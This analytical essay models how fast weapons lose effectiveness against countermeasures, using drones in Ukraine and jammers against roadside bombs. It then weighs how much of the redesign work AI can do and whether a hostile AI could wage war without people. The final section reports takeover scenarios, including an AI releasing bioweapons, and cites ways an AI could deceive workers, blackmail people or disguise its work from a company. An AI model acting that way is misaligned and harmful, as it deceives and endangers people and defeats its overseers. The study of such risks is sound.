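The Ukrainian study of Excalibur gives a starting rate of p = 55% and a half-life of h = 2.2 months. The last column uses the same starting rate but the much shorter half-life from Patt's testimony to Congress.

| Full redesign every | Average success, half-life 2.2 months | Average success, half-life 1.7 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 53% | 45% |
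| Month | 47% | 26% |
| Three months | 36% | 10% |
| Six months | 25% | 5% |
| Year | 14% | 3% |

The share of its starting success that a weapon keeps on average depends only on the ratio of the time between redesigns, T, to the half-life, h. A weapon redesigned once per half-life keeps about 72%. With the shorter half-life, its makers would have to redesign it every five or six days to match what monthly redesign achieves with the longer one.

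More frequent redesign also brings diminishing gains. With the longer half-life, going from six-monthly to monthly redesign almost doubles the average, from 25% to 47%. Going from monthly to weekly takes more than four times as many redesigns and adds only six percentage points. An army with few engineers would do better to put the extra effort into another weapon.

Published cycle times are hard to put into the formula. Schwennesen and colleagues estimate that Ukraine's innovation cycle averages six months, while the founder of TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian drone maker, says Ukrainian firms work on a weekly cycle.

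Both could be right if companies make small changes every week but need about six months for a larger one. However, a small weekly change is not the full redesign assumed in the model.

### What the model leaves out

Many fixes are partial. The JDAM bomb's improved guidance, for example, restored part of its hit rate before Russia stepped up its jamming. If each redesign restores 80% of the previous starting rate, a weapon that began at 55% starts at 14% after the sixth redesign. New versions also reach a force gradually, so some crews are still using the old version when the next is ready.

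Physical limits can prevent a full recovery, however good the engineers are. A decline can also level off. Excalibur's hit rate barely changed between July and August 2023, whereas under the model it would have kept falling toward zero.

How quickly the opponent finds a counter also varies from one version to the next. Before 2024, Russian troops brought down many Ukrainian FPV drones by jamming their control links. In spring 2024, small teams of Ukrainian programmers introduced firmware that ran on the same civilian electronics and made those links much harder to jam. Schwennesen and colleagues report that Russia had to switch to jamming video. Many Ukrainian teams still relied on the firmware in 2026, although its developers had kept adding features. The control link held up for about two years while the video link became the weak point, so a single half-life for the whole drone would not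 capture the difference.

### Do machine forces need constant human redesign?

The best evidence that weapons need continual human work to stay effective is that weapons nobody changed stopped working well. Excalibur became nearly useless, while Russia's guided bombs, whose makers kept changing them, became more accurate. The two weapons faced different jammers, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the claim well.

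Older machines often keep a role after a better one arrives. "One solution does not replace another," Oleksii Kolesnyk of Reactive Drones told Vivdych. Kolesnyk considers jet drones most effective at ranges of about 200 to 600 km. A Ukrainian colonel expects Russia to keep using cheap propeller drones for mass attacks, so defenders would have to prepare for both types.

Sending more drones can also make up for a low success rate. A Ukrainian engineer told Schwennesen and colleagues that the Russians "will just send ten more drones to finish the job." If each drone has a 10% chance of hitting and the failures are independent, ten drones have a 65% chance of at least one hit. For a $500 drone, a fall in the hit rate from 40% to 10% raises the cost per hit from $1,250 to $5,000, which is still a good price for destroying a truck. Ukraine reportedly made 4 million drones in 2025, according to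 Zagorodnyuk, so it too has enough to keep attacking despite many misses.

Drones often fail together, as when a whole fleet loses the one satellite service it shares. Sending many drones works best against countermeasures that run out, such as interceptors, or that sometimes miss, such as shotguns.

A countermeasure also has drawbacks for the side that introduces it. Jet engines made Russia's drones harder to catch, but small turbojets are expensive and hard to obtain, and they burn far more fuel than piston engines. If each change is this expensive and difficult, an opponent may make fewer of them, which would give the other side more time before its next redesign.

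Some countermeasures can only be improved so far, and interceptor drones may reach that limit against jet-powered drones. Russia faces a similar limit in making its drones faster, because a very fast drone is much like a cruise missile, and Ukraine's air-defense missiles already shoot those down routinely. Greater speed forces Ukraine to use scarce missiles, but those missiles can still hit the drone.

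The claim is therefore too strong. A machine force will usually need redesign to keep its success rate against an opponent who adapts, but some parts need it within days and others can go years without it. An army with enough cheap machines can also choose to accept a lower rate. People did most of the redesign in these five cases, but that does not prove that only people could have done it.

### An earlier test: jammers against roadside bombs

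The American campaign against roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan provides a way to check the pattern outside Ukraine. Insurgents set off many of the bombs by radio, and US forces put jammers on their vehicles to block the signal. Here the jammers were the machines that needed constant changes.

In early 2006, 70% of the bombs in some parts of Iraq had radio triggers, according to *If you don't go after the network, you're never going to stop* (Atkinson, 2007). An Army intelligence officer in Baghdad recorded the frequencies in a huge spreadsheet, and a Navy engineer compared them with the frequencies that 14 types of jammer could block. Specialists in the United States then worked out new settings, which the military emailed to units in Iraq. This took weeks, and by then the insurgents were using new frequencies.

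New settings were of little use to troops who couldn't operate the equipment. Some soldiers switched on their jammers and wrongly believed they were protected, while others switched theirs off because the jammers interfered with American radios. Two officers calculated that Iraq needed nearly 300 electronic-warfare specialists, and the Navy agreed to send them. The first 33 arrived in April 2006 and, by Atkinson's account, made an immediate difference.

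One specialist could look after many machines. An Air Force major quoted in the 552nd Air Control Wing's *552 ACW Airmen support CREW; protect lives* was once responsible for almost 500 jammers. Most airmen in this job first took about seven weeks of courses.

The organization behind them was much larger. The Pentagon's effort against roadside bombs began in 2003 with a 12-member Army task force. By November 2008 it had a staff of 3,100, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008). It had fielded over 37,000 jammers and spent more than $2.3 billion on jamming.

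*The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War* (Shachtman, 2011) gives a much higher total of more than 50,000 jammers for over $17 billion. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2009) puts the organization's entire funding through fiscal 2009 at a similar amount, over $16 billion, and that money also paid for intelligence and training. The military services bought some jammers themselves, so the real cost may lie between the two figures.

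Some of the redesign was not a response to insurgents. GAO reports that one vehicle-mounted jammer needed at least 20 proposed changes to correct design flaws after the Pentagon had awarded the contract.

The jammers worked as intended. Within about 18 months, radio-controlled bombs fell to 10% of all roadside bombs in Iraq. Insurgents went back to simpler triggers, and bombs set off by wire rose to 40% of the total. American commanders had wanted this shift, because a wire is in theory easier to find and forces the attacker to be closer.

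The bombing continued all the same. *You can't armor your way out of this problem* (Atkinson, 2007) reports that insurgents carried out an attack every 48 minutes in 2005 and one every 15 minutes in the first seven months of 2007. Casualties per bomb were falling in 2005, but the insurgents made up for it by using more bombs. Roadside bombs killed 440 American troops in the first nine months of 2007, compared with nearly 500 between the March 2003 invasion and August 2005.

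Bomb attacks in Iraq fell sharply by 2008, but the House Armed Services Committee points to other possible reasons, including a new counterinsurgency strategy and a militia's ceasefire. It also criticized officials for measuring success by the number of bombs needed to cause one casualty. If the enemy plants enough bombs, that number can rise while casualties stay the same or increase. The committee concluded that nobody could show which of the organization's programs worked.

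Some equipment lasted for years. The Acorn jammer arrived in Afghanistan in 2003, and its replacement began to reach American forces overseas only in 2006.

The most detailed evidence comes from Afghanistan. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018) analyzed military records of 94,679 events involving roadside bombs between 2006 and 2014. About 39% of the bombs exploded, and troops found the rest first, either in place or in storage. Despite years of new jammers, armor and detectors, bombs were as likely to explode in 2014 as in 2006, and those that exploded were as likely to cause casualties among coalition troops.

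The insurgents' changes were usually cheap. When jammers blocked one kind of radio trigger, the insurgents switched to another that cost about the same. When coalition forces received many metal detectors, the Taliban made bombs with little metal, and in 2010 the coalition sent radar to find those bombs.

A flat success rate could mean that constant redesign was just enough to keep up, or that much of the money was wasted. To find out which, Trebbi and colleagues examined Afghan police and Afghan army units fighting without coalition support, who generally did not update their equipment. Bombs used against these forces became more likely to explode, and more likely to cause casualties when they did. This suggests that coalition troops would also have done worse without new equipment. But Afghan forces took over more of the fighting as foreign troops left, and they had less training and medical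 support, so old equipment may explain only part of the difference.

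## How much of the redesign work AI can do in 2026

AI systems can now do much of the software work in an adaptation cycle, and they have run the design of wings and turbine machinery in simulation. Robots are much further behind on the physical work of building, delivering and repairing machines. Armies publish little about how they use AI for redesign, so most of the evidence comes from civilian tests that resemble one of the seven steps.

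### Noticing a change and finding its cause

Noticing a new countermeasure depends partly on having enough data. Suppose a crew normally hits with 40% of its drones, and a new jammer cuts that to 20%. A crew that flies ten drones a week would then expect two hits instead of four. But even without the jammer, it would get two or fewer about one week in six. If software pools a week's 100 flights from ten such crews, bad luck alone would produce 20 or fewer hits less than one week in 10,000. However, crews have to record their failures first, and the total doesn't show what went wrong.

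Ukraine already uses AI for part of this work. Captain Max Maslii said on the CSIS panel that some Ukrainian air-defense systems use AI to look for patterns in attacks, and that they also compare interception rates with the type of attack and the defenders' readiness and tactics. He gave no figures for how well this works. Another panelist, Vorobiov, doubted that AI could imagine a tactic that people had not already shown it.

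Some robot tests measure a similar skill. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study the AI company Anthropic published in July, tested how well language models could steer a four-legged robot through eleven navigation tasks. In one task, the researchers secretly distorted the steering commands, and the model had to notice and compensate. In another, invisible walls stood between the robot and a goal it could see. An invisible wall is a little like a new jammer, because the machine stops making progress and its camera doesn't show why.

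The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 across the eleven tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% on the invisible walls and the newer Opus 4.7 scored only 3%, although Opus 4.7 was much better at detecting that the robot had not finished a turn. Anthropic and its competitors have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

Finding a cause also takes good hypotheses. R&D World, a trade publication, describes an experiment in which AI agents worked as independent researchers for six days with budgets of $3,000. They competently reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' feedback. Reviewers rejected the papers. AI may do better in a drone workshop, where the question is usually narrower and a few test flights can rule out a wrong answer.

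Google already uses its Gemini 4 Argon model to analyze tasks its robots failed and to turn real situations into simulated training examples, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Google's engineers have an advantage over drone crews because they still have the robot and its records after a failure, while an attack drone that fails is usually lost.

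### Radios that respond to jamming

A radio can do a small part of the cycle by itself. It can measure how many messages arrive intact, treat a sudden drop as a sign of interference and switch to a channel that still works, as the control radios Schwennesen saw in Ukraine already did. A more advanced radio could classify interference by comparing it with labeled examples and learn which response works best against each type.

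That would save pilots work, but the radio could still use only the responses its designers had built in. If the enemy jams every band that the antenna and amplifier can use, changing channels will not help, and somebody has to design new hardware. Like software that recognizes vehicles, software that classifies signals may also mistake something unfamiliar for something familiar.

Armies rarely publish how their radios perform under jamming, so it is hard to judge how long a radio that learns would keep working against an opponent who is also learning.

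### Writing the software

The strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Many of the changes a drone unit needs are tasks of this kind, such as correcting the code that steers the camera. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, applies a stricter test by grading whether AI-written changes are good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

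A model at that level can do a large share of a programmer's work, but somebody or something has to catch its bad changes. Suppose half of its changes are acceptable, and automatic tests catch 90% of the others. Out of 20 changes, ten good ones and, on average, one bad one get through. About one in eleven of the changes that reach the drones is therefore bad, and it may affect a whole fleet.

FrontierCode also doesn't test code against an enemy who studies each new version for weaknesses, or on a drone that has to fly with it. Code that moves a machine has been harder for AI than ordinary programming. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports on CaP-X, a test by Nvidia and three American universities in which twelve leading models wrote programs to control robots. None matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt.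 Giving the models more computing time per problem closed much of the gap, and an army that needs a fix by next week can easily provide that time.

Reviewing the code takes time too. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026), a paper on particle physics software, cites an experiment in which experienced programmers worked about 19% more slowly with AI tools on projects they knew well. The experiment used tools from early 2025, and current models are far better. But the paper's broader argument still applies. If AI writes code faster than people can review it, review limits the speed of the work. A working program is also weaker evidence now that anyone understands how it works.

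### Designing airframes, engines and electronics

AI agents can now run a chain of engineering programs that specialists used to operate one at a time. *TurboAgent* (2026) describes a system that can autonomously turn a written requirement into a final aerodynamic design for turbomachinery, such as compressors and turbines. A language model plans the work and assigns it to specialized agents, which generate designs, quickly predict their performance, improve them and check them in a detailed physics simulation.

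In *Engineering.ai* (2025), a "Chief Engineer" agent led other agents in a study of a drone wing. It found 25 relevant publications, chose which wing shapes and flying conditions to compare, and set up the airflow simulations. The plan for the next stage covered 432 variants of the wing's structure. An engineer could do all of this, but setting up hundreds of simulations is slow and repetitive, so agents could save a lot of time.

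In both cases, people set the goal and the AI checked its designs in simulation. A drone is also harder to redesign than a single wing because its parts affect one another, as General Cherry found with its faster interceptor.

There is less public evidence that AI can redesign electronics. Moving a drone to a new radio band can require a different antenna, amplifier and circuit board, and the board has to use components the factory can buy. AI can help with parts of this job, but no prominent demonstration shows it taking a new drone radio from a written requirement to working hardware.

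### Simulation and flight trials

Simulation works best when engineers know the rules governing what they simulate. Airflow follows the same physics over any wing, so a simulated wing gives a useful estimate of how the real one will fly. Nobody can accurately simulate a jammer that the enemy has not used yet. An AI could therefore test thousands of drone designs against last month's countermeasure and still learn little about how they would perform against a new one.

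Even without an enemy, machines often do worse in the real world than in simulation. Apple researchers trained a control system called HALO on simulated movements, then tried it on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. 第一财经's *平均成功率91%！苹果研究团队披露机器人“大脑”进展* (2026) reports that HALO succeeded in 91% of 360 attempts at single tasks, in six places nobody had scanned or mapped beforehand. This is a good result for skills learned in simulation.

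The researchers also tried three combinations of tasks, ten times each, and the average success rate fell to 70%. In the hardest, the robot had to duck under an obstacle, walk to a target and push a box, and it succeeded five times out of ten. Errors add up over a longer job, since three steps that each succeed 91% of the time will all succeed only about 75% of the time. People still had to write the prompts and design the key poses for each new physical task.

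Unfamiliar surroundings may be a bigger problem. *具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻”* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the robot industry, reports that leading robot models score above 97% on benchmarks with fixed scenes. On two benchmarks with changed scenes, one model scored 47.4 and another succeeded 53.9% of the time. These two benchmarks also use different tasks, so the new scenes may explain only part of the drop.

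The models that Berman and colleagues tested were also 200 to 400 times too slow to balance a legged robot in real time. Balancing one would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers paused their simulator while each model decided what to do. This slowness is less of a problem for redesign than for flying, because an AI that redesigns drones can write a small, fast program to fly them.

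For drones, the equivalent test is a flight against real countermeasures. The 2026 Ukrainian trial of seven self-steering drones took up to 21 flights to cover a single situation. An AI can plan such a trial and analyze the results, but the flights take as long as before.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Scientists already have this problem. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined a survey of 637 American and British scientists with data on how people use Google's Gemini models. By their own estimates, the scientists saved nearly seven hours a week on average by using AI. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Most of the study's lead researchers work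 for Google, which sells AI.

AI also helps less with physical experiments than with work at a computer, Hall reports from the same study in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. And scientists spend part of the time they save dealing with the AI's output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of their requests, and more often when the work required more expertise.

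Drone makers could end up in the same position. Suppose a test range can try five changes a week, and AI raises proposals from five a week to 50. After four weeks, 180 proposals would be waiting for a test. AI would still help if it could pick the five most promising each week, but someone would have to measure how good its choices were.

Faster design also shortens the whole cycle by a smaller proportion, because the other stages take as long as before. Suppose noticing, diagnosis and design take four weeks, testing takes two, and production, distribution and training take six, for a total of 12. If AI does the first four weeks' work ten times as fast, the cycle falls by 30% to 8.4 weeks, and even doing that work instantly would leave eight weeks.

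*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI will speed up a field more if people can automate more of its checking. Mathematics and theoretical computer science have an advantage because a computer can check a proof. People can only partly automate the checking of drone software. A computer can check that a program runs and passes its tests, but this doesn't show that the program will defeat a jammer, because that also depends on the jammer.

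War provides an unusual number of real tests. An army that uses 200,000 drones a month could randomly load one of two software versions onto each drone and compare the hit rates. With 1,000 flights for each version, it could reliably detect an improvement from 30% to 37%. This would require good records and commanders willing to fly a version that might be worse, but it would let an AI learn from results without waiting for a test range.

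### Building and delivering new drones

The best-known recent test of an AI-controlled robot in a factory took place on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Google DeepMind's new robot model, announced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), controlled the arms and hands of humanoid robots, while a second model kept track of the job. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time.

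Google DeepMind called this a proof of concept. It did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long they worked or how fast the line was moving, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If 96% is the success rate for each part, a robot would fill about two-thirds of ten-part containers and about one-third of 25-part containers without a mistake, and somebody would have to find and correct the mistakes in the rest.

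The robots' skills are uneven across other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, took down a hanging cup and put it on a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. The earlier model managed 0%, 29% and 0%, so progress is fast.

None of these tests involved assembling a drone. Ordinary machines can already do a fixed task quickly and reliably, so factories don't need humanoid robots for every job. Robots that can learn new jobs would be most useful when a redesign changes the task, because someone then has to set the ordinary machines up again. But most humanoid robots are not yet doing factory work. 虎嗅网 reports that humanoid shipments almost quadrupled in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but fewer than one in five were for production, while more than 60% went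 to research and education.

Connected machines can download new software, but new radios and motors have to go to the front by road. Self-driving ground robots can do little of this delivery work so far. According to Euromaidan Press, Oleh Fedoryshyn of the robot maker DevDroid pointed out that Tesla took ten years to make its car autopilot work, even with marked roads.

### Repairing damaged machines

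General-purpose language models are also getting better at controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) had several of them control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten attempts in scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

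OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. Those three tasks account for 30 of its successes, and it succeeded in 31 of its 70 attempts at the others, or 44%. Together, the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

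The results are much better than those from July, when Berman and colleagues found that no model could get the same type of robot to stand up from the ground. But they also found that a model's score depends heavily on the controls it gets, so differences between the two tests may explain part of the improvement.

Of the ten tasks, fitting a part onto a cart is the closest to repair, but it is still very different from the work of a drone workshop. In the simulation, the part and its position were already known. A technician with a crashed drone first has to find the fault, often inside a bent or broken frame, and may have to improvise if the right spare is missing. The simulation also left out the cold, the mud and the need to work near enemy fire.

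Touch is another weakness. HALO relies mainly on its camera, and its performance drops when an object is out of view, as often happens when a hand is inside a machine. Language models that moved a robot arm directly, without a ready-made controller, finished at most 5.5% of their kitchen tasks in Berman and colleagues' tests. Systems built for robot arms did far better. The best language models could supervise those systems with only a small loss of performance and helped with tasks the systems could not do alone.

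An army could throw away damaged $500 FPV drones instead of repairing them, but it would still have to repair radars, vehicles and factory machines.

### Retraining crews and machines

In a force with few people, much of the last step would be training software, and AI can do some of this. Berman and colleagues gave AI models a computer with a graphics processor and four hours to train a controller for a legged robot, and let them choose the training method and what to reward. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview consistently produced the best controllers. On simpler tasks, though, most models did better by writing a control program than by training one.

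The skills could also be narrow. When the researchers started the four-legged robot in random positions, including on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to stand. Conditions in war change constantly, and recognition models, for example, still depend on people to collect and label new footage.

Human crews need retraining too. An AI could write a new procedure within minutes of a design change and answer soldiers' questions about it. But pilots also need months of practice, and nobody seems to have measured how much AI teaching would shorten that practice.

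### The evidence step by step

The table adds repair to the seven steps, because a force without people would also have to do its own.

| Step | Done by AI or other software | Done with people | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Detecting a jammed radio channel | Finding patterns in air attacks | Recognizing an unfamiliar countermeasure in combat |
| Diagnose | Correcting some steering errors in robot tests | Analyzing robots' failed tasks | Finding the cause when the drone is lost |
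| Design software | Many programming tasks of a day or more | Deciding which changes are good enough | Keeping a drone's code ahead of an adapting enemy |
| Design hardware | Turbomachinery and wing studies in simulation | Setting the goals and requirements | Taking a new drone or radio from requirement to working hardware |
| Test | Setting up and running simulations | Trials of real robots and drones | Running flight trials without people |
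| Produce | Sorting metal brackets in a proof of concept | Running the rest of the production line | Building drones in a factory without people |
| Distribute | Sending software to connected machines | Moving supplies with ground robots | Getting new hardware to a whole force |
| Retrain | Training some robot controllers | Updating recognition models | Retraining drone crews |
| Repair | Fitting a known part in simulation | Workshop repairs | Finding and fixing faults in the field |

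## Whether an AI adversary could keep its machines effective without people

Recent wars suggest a reassuring argument about an AI that fought people for control:

1. Machines lose effectiveness against an opponent who adapts.
2. Restoring it takes redesign, tests and physical work.
3. An AI adversary would not have the people or robots to do that work.
4. Human defenders would keep adapting.
5. An AI's campaign with machines would therefore stall.

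The cases broadly support the first two premises, although an army with enough cheap machines can tolerate a low success rate for a long time. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine learning could perform tasks they were trained for, but could not adapt to the battlefield without people to fine-tune them. AI can now do much more of that software work.

The best-known writers on AI takeover discuss parts of this argument, but seldom the contest between weapons and countermeasures. Most ask whether an AI could win, or whether it could run its own power plants and factories afterward.

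### A war that ends before the first cycle

Adapting helps defenders only if they survive long enough to do it. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, the defenders don't survive that long. An AI spends about three months covering the land around people with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. The drones never face an organized opponent, so nobody has time to learn to counter them.

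A slower attack could also end before countermeasures made its weapons ineffective. If a weapon's success rate halves every 2.2 months, as in the Ukrainian study of Excalibur shells, an unchanged weapon would average 93% of its starting success rate over a two-week campaign. Even with Patt's half-life of 1.7 weeks, it would average 68%. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reports that a new drone in Ukraine stays useful for two to six months.

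The AI might also choose when to attack. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) compares hostile AI systems to a population planning a revolt, which mostly avoids attacks that would fail and waits until it sees a real chance of winning. If the AI waited, defenders would have no earlier fighting to learn from.

But a short campaign is difficult because it has to succeed almost completely. Michael Vermeer, who led a 2025 study of extinction risk at RAND, an American research organization, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, many of them in communities that had cut themselves off. Killing them would take further operations, which would give them time to adapt. Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable,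 numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. By adaptable they meant able to survive disasters, for example by moving toward the poles in a hotter climate. They did not consider whether people could keep countering an AI's weapons.

Extinction is also a much harder goal than control. An AI that had destroyed most armies and arms factories would face opponents who could still have good ideas but could no longer build much, so they would adapt very slowly.

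Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sets defenders an easier goal than outright victory. He argues in *My response to AI 2027* that an AI already in a powerful position has a strong reason not to attack if the attack would probably fail at least in part. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepted that events would probably be less clean than in the scenario and could imagine "a messy war" instead. Countermeasures would matter again in such a war, though Kokotajlo still thought the AI would have the advantage.

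### A software fix, then a new airframe

In a longer war, an AI might redesign its weapons faster than people could. Karnofsky estimates that training the first AI with human-level abilities might take 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy might take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year, more than a thousand times the number of people who work at Intel or Google. If one copy in a thousand worked on countermeasures, the AI would have 300,000 engineers on the problem.

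Those engineers would still have to wait for trials and parts. Suppose an AI runs a force of attack drones that recognize vehicles by camera. The defenders cover their vehicles so that the drones no longer recognize them, and the drones need new software. After the AI updates the software, the defenders bring in interceptors that can outrun the drones, which then need a new airframe.

| Step | Software fix by people | Software fix by AI | New airframe by people | New airframe by AI |
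|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and diagnose | 7 days | 2 days | 7 days | 2 days |
| Record examples of the change | 7 days | 7 days | – | – |
| Design | 14 days | 1 day | 42 days | 4 days |
| Build prototypes | – | – | 21 days | 21 days |
| Flight trials | 7 days | 7 days | 21 days | 21 days |
| Produce and deliver | 1 day | 1 day | 91 days | 91 days |
| Total | 36 days | 18 days | 182 days | 139 days |

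The software times for people are based on Ukrainian cases. Zvook needs about a week to record enough examples of a new drone, Ukraine reportedly updates its drone software every two weeks, and connected machines can download a new version within a day. The airframe times are based on Ukraine's response to the Geran-4, which took about three months to reach field tests and roughly three more to stop nearly 80% of the jet drones. F-16s stopped some of them, so a real change of airframe may take longer. The division of time within each three-month period and the length of the software trials are assumptions. The AI's times are based on the assumption that it diagnoses a problem in two days and designs at least ten times as fast as people.

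On these figures, AI halves the time needed for a software fix but cuts the time for a new airframe by only about a quarter. If the drones' success rate halves every 2.2 months, it will have fallen to 83% of its starting level when the AI finishes the software fix, compared with 69% when people do the work. By the time the new airframe is ready, the rate will have fallen to 24% with AI and 15% with people, so even the AI's drones will perform poorly for months.

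The AI could try to save time on the other steps too. It could prepare several airframes before the war and keep them secret, which would help if it had guessed the defenders' next move. It could also test new versions in combat by giving each to a small part of the force and comparing the results, but that would use up machines and show the defenders what was coming. Skipping trials altogether would be riskier, because a bad update can disable a whole fleet of identical machines at once.

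Faster factories would help the most. If prototypes and production took half as long, the new airframe would be ready in 83 days instead of 139. That saves 56 days, more than the 43 days the AI saves by speeding up diagnosis and design.

Defenders face the same delays when they need new hardware. The advantage goes to whichever side can make a cheap change that forces the other to make an expensive one. Covering a vehicle is cheap, but so is the software fix that defeats the cover. Fast interceptors are expensive for defenders too, as Ukraine found when it had to counter Russia's jets.

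### Building more machines instead

An AI with enough factories might not need a high success rate. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses standard data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder explained in an interview with Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, that the method uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labor were free. The estimate is meant to hold even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

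Growth at that pace would not make up for the falling success rate of a weapon that nobody redesigned. If output doubles in a year while the success rate halves every 2.2 months, the force ends the year with about 5% as many hits per month as it started with. To keep the number of hits constant, it would have to double its output every 2.2 months.

Weapons production can grow much faster than a whole economy, at least for a while. Ukraine's monthly use of drones rose about twentyfold between 2024 and 2025. Even a twentyfold increase would leave the AI with less than half as many hits after a year, and no country could repeat such an increase many times.

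Combining growth with redesign would work much better. If the AI introduced a new airframe every 139 days, as in the example, and each one restored the original success rate, its drones would average about 53% of that rate. Building roughly twice as many drones would make up for the loss.

But Binder's calculation assumes an economy that already runs without human workers. It shows how quickly such an economy might expand and does not address how an AI would get one.

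### How many people an AI still needs

In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, describes a self-sufficient AI population as one that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain its power supply and buildings, and eventually to mine quartz, make chips and build new data centers. Cotra thinks such a population could exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

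The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects self-sufficient AI to take much longer. He gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra disagreed mainly about physical work. Lee points out that a robot is not much use if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. Even if robots do 99% of a job, somebody has to be there for the remaining 1%, including at a particular mine in Chile if a material comes from there.

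Lee also doubts that an AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Cotra replied that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable, or that a sufficiently capable AI could learn it by trial and error. Trial and error would also take time in a war, and Ukrainian companies ruined plenty of fiber while they learned to wind spools.

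Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. Lee gives the same range for a future society in which an AI makes the decisions and people do the physical jobs that robots can't.

Fighting a war for a year is in some ways easier than self-sufficiency, because an AI with stocks of chips and fuel could put off mining quartz. In other ways it is harder, because machines that can maintain themselves in peacetime may still fail against an enemy who keeps finding new ways to stop them. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires the AI to cope with scarcity, pollution and solar storms, but not with an intelligent opponent.

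RAND's extinction study also concentrates on upkeep. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's four requirements, including the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers." An AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act physically. If it killed enough people, the infrastructure it now depends on would almost certainly shut down. An AI that attacked its workforce too early would therefore lose its engineers and repair crews.

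### Labor without consent

An AI adversary that needs human labor may not need human agreement. Karnofsky describes several ways it could get help. It could earn money and hire people to rent property and servers, which would officially belong to them. It could deceive workers about the purpose of a job, blackmail or threaten them, or promise them good treatment once it was in charge. It could also make a company believe that its AI systems were doing their normal work when they were working on something else.

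People sometimes help the other side in a war. In 2026, some Russians got around the Starlink whitelist by paying Ukrainians to register terminals for them. Experience in evading countermeasures also spreads to groups outside regular armies. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. People linked to cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to get drone training, but the attacks had increased before those reports, so the training can't explain the rise. Kempkey and colleagues add that human skill, not AI knowledge, has spread so far. An AI adversary could try to recruit people with this kind of experience.

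An AI could get far more labor from a state than it could hire in secret. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that war may push governments to deploy AI systems before they are safe, and to use them in place of scarce officials in intelligence and decision-making. They call this the most speculative part of their study, and it depends on countries at war getting access to very capable AI. If governments did this, a hostile AI could have soldiers, factories and test ranges, and its workers would believe they were defending their country. The whole adaptation cycle could then run much as it does in Ukraine today.

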